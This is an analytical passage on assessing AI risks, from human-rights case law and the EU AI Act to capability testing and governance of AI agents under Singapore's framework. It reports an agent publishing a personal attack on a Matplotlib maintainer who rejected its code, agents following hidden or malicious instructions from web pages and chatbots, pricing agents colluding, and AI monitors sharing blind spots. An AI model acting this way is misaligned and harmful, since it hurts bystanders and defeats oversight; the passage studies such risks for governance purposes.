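In April 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. The waste buried houses below it and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities about methane two years earlier, and the authorities did not need to identify the residents individually to know that people lived below the tip. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said that the duty to protect life applies to any public or private activity that could endanger it, and above all to inherently dangerous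 industrial activities.

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court went further. It found that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to deal with waste that businesses and criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned for decades in a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people live. The applicants did not have to prove that the pollution had caused their particular illnesses, and scientific uncertainty about its exact effects on any one of them did not remove the state's duty.

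This answers part of the argument. The victims in Campania were a population, and much of the harm came from other people's crimes. A state could not excuse itself because others had dumped the waste, and by the same reasoning it could hardly ignore a known danger to its hospitals because the attacker would be a hacker. Britain is bound by the same Convention, and its institute has published evidence of what Mythos Preview can do. A claimant could at least use that evidence to show that the government knew of the danger.

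Still, both dangers were physical and local, and the authorities had known about them for years. The Court rejected some applicants in the Italian case because they lived outside the municipalities the government had identified as affected, but a cyberattack has no such boundary. The duties also fall on states, so a company has to assess the hazard only if a state requires it to. Neither judgment provides a way to compare a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster with a certain but smaller harm.

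Methods that do not average across rights, such as Mantelero's, help with this only if the assessor rates the risk to life as very high. The rating may be lower if the method combines severity with a likelihood that looks tiny.

The AI Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity, so Gasiola and colleagues take up the question. The obvious method is to multiply the two, as in the calculation of 1,000 deaths. They object that multiplication can classify an extreme harm as minimal if it is rare enough. If the yearly chance in the example were 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 0.001 deaths, less than that of an everyday hazard such as a slippery staircase.

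They argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" order, in which an assessor first asks how bad the harm would be and estimates probability only for harms above a severity threshold. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, because the interference is severe, whatever its probability. The list of high-risk uses works similarly. A company first checks whether its system is on the list, and only then whether it can claim an exception for insignificant risk. Gasiola and colleagues combine this order with a balancing test, which also considers the system's benefits and the cost of regulating it.

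Assessing severity first is probably right for catastrophic hazards, because it keeps an assessor from dismissing a hazard with a guess about its probability. But it doesn't determine which scenarios deserve attention, so assessors would still need something like the 1986 American rule on credible scientific evidence. Their analysis also concerns how the Act classifies systems, so applying it to a model like Mythos extends it beyond its original subject.

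### Present harms and accumulated ones

Some researchers think talk of catastrophe is harmful because it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual harms, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

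Discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list in the EU's code of practice, which gives this view some support. Providers have a limited number of testers, and regulators have limited staff to read their reports.

There is better evidence about public opinion, and it suggests that warnings about existential risk don't distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This shows that people can care about both, but the critics are mostly concerned with how legislatures and companies divide their budgets, which the experiments didn't test.

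The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. *Two types of AI existential risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society. Each problem is survivable on its own, but they make one another worse until the society collapses after a shock it could once have absorbed.

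If a cyberattack disables one hospital's computers, ambulances can go to others in the region, but if criminals attack five hospitals in the same week, the ambulances may have nowhere to go, even though each attack is of a familiar kind. An assessor who studied only attacks on single hospitals would still help assess this larger danger, as long as somebody combined the results.

If Kasirzadeh is right, assessing discrimination or surveillance also helps to prevent catastrophe, so the choice between present and catastrophic harms is partly a false one. But the theory is very hard to test, because almost any harm could eventually contribute to a collapse and nobody knows how much a society can take. The theory is more useful as a reason to connect assessments than as a guide to which ones to do first.

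### Holding capability tests to the same standard

If impact assessments can miss a model's capabilities, the natural alternative is to test the model. Those tests deserve the same scrutiny, because a test of hacking ability is useful only if its result helps predict how well the model could attack real systems.

The AI Security Institute notes that its simulated company had no staff watching for intruders and lacked many ordinary defences, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. The sample is also small. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could reasonably lie anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

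Anthropic's tests had the opposite problem, because they were too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in one well-known set on every one of ten attempts, so Anthropic no longer considers that set informative. A perfect score shows only the minimum the model can do. With few hard tests left, Anthropic relied increasingly on staff opinion. It also admitted that it had found oversights late in the process that could have made it underestimate the model, and that it was not confident it had found them all.

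The limits are even clearer in biology. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with doctorates in biology had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made it fail. Twelve people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. But ten people with the older Opus 4.5 made only 5.6. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three days, which may explain the difference, or it may be chance. With groups this small, it is hard to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

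Planning on paper is also much easier than working in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet, and gave both groups practical tasks in a laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

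This is important evidence against reading too much into question-and-answer tests. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on difficult virology questions on which human experts averaged 22%. Models of that generation did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, though someone who saw only those scores might have expected them to.

The trial also doesn't show that the models gave no help. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and so few people finished the core set that the trial could have missed even a large effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The models tested were from mid-2025, and the result may not hold for the several generations released since.

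A trial like this takes months, so the hardest problem is a sudden jump in capability. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

The cyber case partly supports that doubt. Anthropic's tests revealed the jump in capability before the public had access to the model, whereas Snap, OpenAI and X did not identify the problems with their chatbots before release. But the tests revealed it only after Anthropic had trained the model, and probably after its staff had begun to use it. In March the company had described exploitation as a weakness of its best public model, and by April it was withholding Mythos because of its ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

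Jumps like this can come from steady progress. If an attack has 20 steps and fails when any one of them does, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the whole attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8 to the 20th power). A successor that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it in 36%. Testers who record only finished attacks see this as a sudden leap, but recording individual steps would show them a moderate improvement from which they could predict the rise in completed attacks. The institute's simulation records steps, and Opus 4.6 was completing half of them on average before any model had finished the whole attack.

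Biologists can't easily copy this approach. Testers can run a simulated network as often as they like, but laboratory work needs people, equipment and weeks for cells to grow. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic was about to start using Mythos Preview.

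## AI agents whose tasks and affected parties are unknown in advance

A model that can carry out a 20-step cyberattack can also do office jobs of similar length, such as planning a trade fair or chasing unpaid invoices. Companies sell such models as AI agents. A chat assistant's bad advice usually does no harm until somebody follows it, but an agent can send an email or make a payment itself. The person who gives it a job may not know which steps it will take or whom those steps will affect. An assessor therefore struggles to describe the agent's effects even when its purpose is clear.

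Singapore has gone further than most countries in advising companies on this. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the digital ministry, presents the framework of 22 January 2026 as the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The version discussed here is the May update, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the government agency that develops and regulates the country's digital industries. IMDA published it after more than 60 companies had commented. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

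### Limiting an agent before it starts

A company that follows the framework first decides whether a job suits an agent, since software with fixed rules does some jobs better. IMDA lists factors that make an agent riskier.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Data | Public information | Customers' personal data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions |
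| Outside systems | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Permitted actions | Reading a database | Changing it, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
| Freedom of action | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task | Listing the action points from a meeting | Applying a subtle policy on sharing data |
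| Operator | The company itself | A vendor that reveals little about its agent |
| System | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents handing work to each other |

Only the first row depends mainly on what the agent is for. A company can fill in most of the others by looking at the agent's accounts, tools and instructions, before anyone gives it a particular task. But no row covers how many outsiders the agent could harm or how vulnerable they are, although several cover ways the agent could reach them.

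The next step is to reduce the risk by giving the agent only the access it needs. IMDA prefers technical barriers to written instructions because an agent that is told not to use a tool may still use it, but can't if it has no access. An agent should also have no more rights than the person who authorises it, so that an intern can't read the payroll by asking an agent to.

For the remaining risks, IMDA recommends checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next action. These should cover high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. People tire of approving things, so the company should also check whether approvers almost never reject anything or answer within seconds, which probably means they have stopped reading the requests.

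Dayos, a business software company that contributed a case study to the framework, scored every type of request to its IT helpdesk for severity, reversibility and how feasible it was for a person to check each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

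This is a sensible way to sort tasks, but Dayos is rather optimistic about reversibility. It treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. The company can cancel access that the agent granted by mistake, but that doesn't recover any personnel files the recipient has already copied.

### A search for a cheaper supplier

Suppose a furniture maker spends €200,000 a year on cardboard boxes, and the office manager tells an AI agent to find a cheaper supplier. The agent gets its own email address, a web browser, three years of purchase records, the list of approved suppliers, and a payment card for samples. The company can know some things about this job in advance.

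| | Known beforehand | Unknown beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | An email address of its own; permission to read the purchase records | Which records it will open, and whom they mention |
| Spending limit | €300 | What it will buy, and from whom |
| Reachable systems | Email, the web, the purchase records, the supplier list | Which firms it will contact, and what it will read on their websites |
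| Reversible actions | Drafting an email, editing the supplier list | Whether a colleague will rely on a wrong entry before someone corrects it |
| Irreversible actions | Sending an email, paying for a sample | What the emails will reveal |
| Steps | A maximum number, if the company sets one | Which steps, and in what order |

The spending limit works whatever the agent does. If the agent pays a fake online shop, the company loses at most €300. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, has extended the idea to its agent that runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the personnel director chooses which employees' records the agent can use and sets a limit on total transfers, and the hardware blocks anything beyond that.

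The agent's emails have no such limit. Suppose a note in the purchase records says that Mr Costa, the current supplier's salesman, missed two deliveries because he was having chemotherapy. The agent writes to six rival firms, explains why the company is unhappy with its supplier, and mentions the chemotherapy. An assessment of buying boxes would be unlikely to consider Mr Costa, and the manager may have forgotten the note.

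Google and three Singaporean government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One task was to help people apply for social assistance, and IMDA reports that in a significant number of cases the agent put irrelevant personal details into the application. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes presumed that it had to include everything it had received. That explanation may be unreliable. IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer.

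### Assessing permissions instead of purposes

The furniture maker can go through the agent's permissions and consider what the agent could do with each one, and to whom, even though it can't list the effects of finding a cheaper supplier. The agent could delete a good supplier from the supplier list, but the company could restore the entry from a backup. If the agent had access only to the purchase records, it could read about Mr Costa but couldn't tell anyone. If it had access only to email, it could send strangers unwanted messages but would have no confidential information to reveal.

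The serious risks come from combinations of tools. An agent with access to both the records and email can reveal Mr Costa's illness. If it also has a browser, a fraudster could hide instructions on a web page to make the agent send him the records. IMDA recommends tracing how such untrusted material could move from the web page to the model and on to the tools. In the tests with Google, an agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to.

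This is much less work than assessing every course of action. An agent that has 12 permitted actions and takes ten steps could follow any of 12 to the tenth power, or about 62 billion, sequences. Checking one per second would take nearly 2,000 years. But there are only 298 entries to check if the assessor looks at single actions (12), pairs (66) and sets of three (220). A small team could review those in a week or two, and most would be harmless.

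However, the count makes the agent look easier to assess than it is, because it treats "send an email" as one action, when an email can contain any text and go to anyone. The furniture maker could replace email with a form that has fields for the size of the boxes, the quantity and the delivery date. That would stop the agent from mentioning Mr Costa, but it would also stop it from negotiating. An agent that operates a whole computer has no such list of 12 actions. IMDA notes that it can do whatever a person can do with a computer and a browser, so assessing its permissions is about as hard as assessing everything an office worker might do in a day.

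At that point, a company has to narrow the permissions until it can assess them, or accept a risk it doesn't understand. Narrowing them makes the agent less useful, which is the same conflict Boine and Rolnick found in the EU's high-risk rules. Permissions are still easier to narrow than purposes, because a company can enforce the new limit with a setting instead of trusting anyone to follow the manual.

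### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent harmed someone who had never used it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. On 10 February an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a code change that seemed to make part of the library about 36% faster, according to NDTV. Shambaugh rejected it because the project reserves some easy tasks for human beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally. It replied to the rejection with a link to the post (Willison, 2026) and later published an apology.

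The proposal, the rejection and the attack were all public, and Mossdorf gives the same sequence of events in *WTF*. Whether the agent acted alone is less certain. Its operator came forward some days later, but only anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator describing a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix errors in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, including "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

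Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them as evidence for the first explanation. But no outsider has seen the agent's full logs, and the operator had reasons to play down their own part. Shambaugh is both the victim and the main source, but he describes the evidence against his preferred explanation in some detail.

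The agent's instructions were fairly tame. They described it as a "scientific programming God" and included directions not to "stand down" when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could rewrite its instructions, and the operator doesn't know when the line about standing down appeared. So even an assessor who had read the original instructions might have approved a different agent from the one that attacked Shambaugh.

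It is hard to find anyone who clearly had to assess this agent. The operator, if a private person, was not a deployer under the EU AI Act, which also does not list fixing software errors as a high-risk use. The operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent was doing. The companies' duty to assess loss of control concerns risks on a far larger scale than one blog post. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that, according to IMDA, was released with limited security controls. Matplotlib had a rule about who could do its beginners' tasks, but it could hardly assess a stranger's agent.

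Assessing the agent's permissions would have come close to identifying the risk of attacks on maintainers within minutes, whereas assessing its purpose, fixing errors, might have missed it. The agent could publish anything about anyone on a public website without anyone reading it first, and other people could copy the text before the operator took it down. The maintainers it dealt with every day were the most exposed.

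A human checkpoint before publication is the obvious measure, and IMDA's advice on OpenClaw recommends enforcing such approvals through the system and not leaving the agent unsupervised for long. But a checkpoint only helps if the person reviews what they approve, and an operator who writes "you respond, dont ask me" would probably have approved the post unread. As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's own data but not Shambaugh.

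Even a duty on every operator would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents harmed it during internal testing in July 2026, before there was any deployment or deployer.

### Combined agents and separate purposes in EU law

A company might try to escape the EU's high-risk rules by dividing a sensitive job among several agents. At the bank in the earlier example, one agent could extract an applicant's income from the statements, another could compare it with the lending policy, and a third could write a recommendation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat the three as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Slaughter and May, another law firm, says the rule is meant to stop companies from designing their systems to get around the law.

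This closes a loophole for agents that somebody has deliberately combined, but it is harder to apply when agents interact in the course of their work. The furniture maker's agent might ask a box maker's agent for 60 days to pay, and the box maker's agent might consult a third agent about whether the furniture maker's owner pays her debts. Together they could influence a decision about her credit, although nobody designed the combination or wrote down a purpose for it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the Act divides responsibilities among companies in a supply chain, which may settle some of these cases.

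The classification still depends on the intended purpose, which the provider must determine before releasing the system. An agent sold only for buying office supplies would not be high-risk. But suppose it calculates that smaller boxes would save more money than a new supplier, and starts comparing freelancers by name to design them. It would then be doing something close to recruitment, which is on the high-risk list, although neither the provider nor the manager intended this.

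Agents that can do many kinds of work also pose a difficulty for data protection law, because the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), from the French data protection authority (CNIL) and a council on AI and digital technology (CIANum), points out that such agents make it harder even to identify what processing takes place. The British regulator, the ICO, sees a risk that organisations will set overly broad purposes to leave room for open-ended tasks.

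The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies to set a specific purpose for each processing activity, even if the agent can do much more. The furniture maker would then write "choose a supplier of boxes" rather than "office support". Guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, *Agent-Based Artificial Intelligence from a Data Protection Perspective* (2026), makes this easier by treating an agent as a means of processing, like any other office system. The same agent can serve several processing operations, so the company can assess its supplier search separately from its payroll.

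An agent's memory can undo this separation. CIANum and CNIL distinguish the context of a task, which the system deletes when the task ends, from memory that persists between tasks. If the agent stores the note about Mr Costa's illness in its persistent memory, it may use the note months later, when the manager asks for a guest list for the company's anniversary dinner. Deleting the original file may not help, because the user can't easily check whether a copy remains in that agent's memory or another's. CIANum and CNIL therefore suggest keeping agents' memories separate and giving users a button that stops the agent immediately.

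### Reassessing an agent while it runs

If an assessment made in advance can't identify the people an agent will affect, a company can assess again just before the agent acts. Once the agent has drafted an email to a particular firm, the recipient and the text are known. A check before the agent sends it can catch the sentence about Mr Costa, which nobody could have predicted when filling in the earlier form.

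IMDA recommends two ways of reviewing an agent again. In the slower one, the company decides in advance which events will trigger a new review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, odd behaviour by the agent, or a change in the law. A small edit to the agent's instructions might need only a quick look, while a change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately. This approach is stricter than the duty to update in Article 27 of the AI Act.

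The faster version checks individual actions as the agent takes them. CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files freely but needs permission to change them or run commands. A user can permanently approve a type of command, such as one that downloads documentation. CodeBuddy can still require approval for a later command that looks similar but also writes an unexpected file.

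The drug company MSD combines this with ordinary impact assessments. It sorts its agents into five levels by how freely they can act. The lowest levels go through a light procedure and the middle ones through an AI impact assessment. MSD does not consider a prior assessment enough for the highest levels, and won't enable them until it has software that enforces company policy while an agent is running.

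These examples give little evidence of how well such checks work. In the framework, the companies describe their own systems and give no figures for how many harmful actions the checks stop or how many harmless ones they block. The tests with Google found mistakes that a check would have to catch, such as the irrelevant personal details, but they don't show how often a check would catch them. Before relying on run-time checks, a company should therefore test them with planted errors, such as an email that mentions a fictional salesman's illness.

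The most practical objection to run-time checks is the time they take. If the furniture maker gives its agent 300 tasks a month with 25 actions each, and a person needs one minute to approve an action, the approvals take 7,500 minutes, or 125 hours. That is most of a full-time job, and the company bought the agent to save work. If people approve only the four irreversible actions in each task, the total falls to 20 hours. But someone must first identify correctly which actions are irreversible, so run-time checks don't replace the earlier assessment.

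GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, found another way to reduce the number of approvals. Its programming agents can run some commands without asking for permission in an isolated part of the computer, where a mistake can do little damage. GovTech also introduced the agents in stages, starting with its own staff and less critical systems, without connections to outside tools. Isolation works well for code, but it can't help with an email to a supplier, which has to reach the supplier to be useful.

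Agents also work faster than the people who supervise them. If an agent sends an email every two seconds and its supervisor takes five minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have sent 150 emails by then. A company can avoid this by holding every message until someone approves it, but then the agent can work only as fast as that person approves messages.

IMDA suggests that other agents could do some of the monitoring. They would be fast enough to keep up and would cost less than people. But a monitoring agent that runs on the same model may make the same mistake and miss the problem with the sentence about Mr Costa. As with ChatGPT's conversations, somebody also has to decide first what the monitor should look for. For high-stakes actions, a fixed rule that blocks personal data from the records is probably safer than a check by a similar model.

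### When many agents act at once

Run-time checks also examine one company's agent at a time, but IMDA describes several problems that can arise only when agents interact. A customer service agent may offer refunds to resolve complaints quickly while another agent, responsible for revenue, blocks them. Pricing agents at competing firms may observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this with simpler pricing programs and are now studying it with agents built on language models.

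Harm can also build up without any fault in the agents. Suppose 500 companies in a region each have an agent look for cheaper boxes once a month, and each agent emails 30 of the region's 60 box makers. Each box maker would then receive 250 requests a month on average (500 × 30 ÷ 60). At 20 minutes per quotation, answering them would take about 83 hours, or half of a full-time job, and most of the requests would never lead to an order. An assessor at any one of the companies would still rightly consider its agent's requests harmless, because the agent sends each box maker at most one polite email a month.

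A regulator could at least have tested the model that the ten banks in the earlier example shared, but the 500 agents here could run on different models. The box makers might respond by using agents to answer the requests, which would save the 83 hours but let both sides send far more messages. The pricing problem could then arise, because the box makers' agents could watch each other's quotations all day.

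IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately, because a company can't predict their joint behaviour from tests of each one. A company can test its own agents together, but it usually can't include its suppliers' agents, because it doesn't know how those agents work and their owners may replace them at any time.

A competition authority or a trade association would be better placed to notice the combined effect, if it could tell which messages came from agents. Giving every agent a unique identity that others can verify, as IMDA advises, would help. This is mainly meant to let a company keep track of its own agents, but if the agents also showed their identities to the box makers they contacted, those firms could count the requests and report the total.
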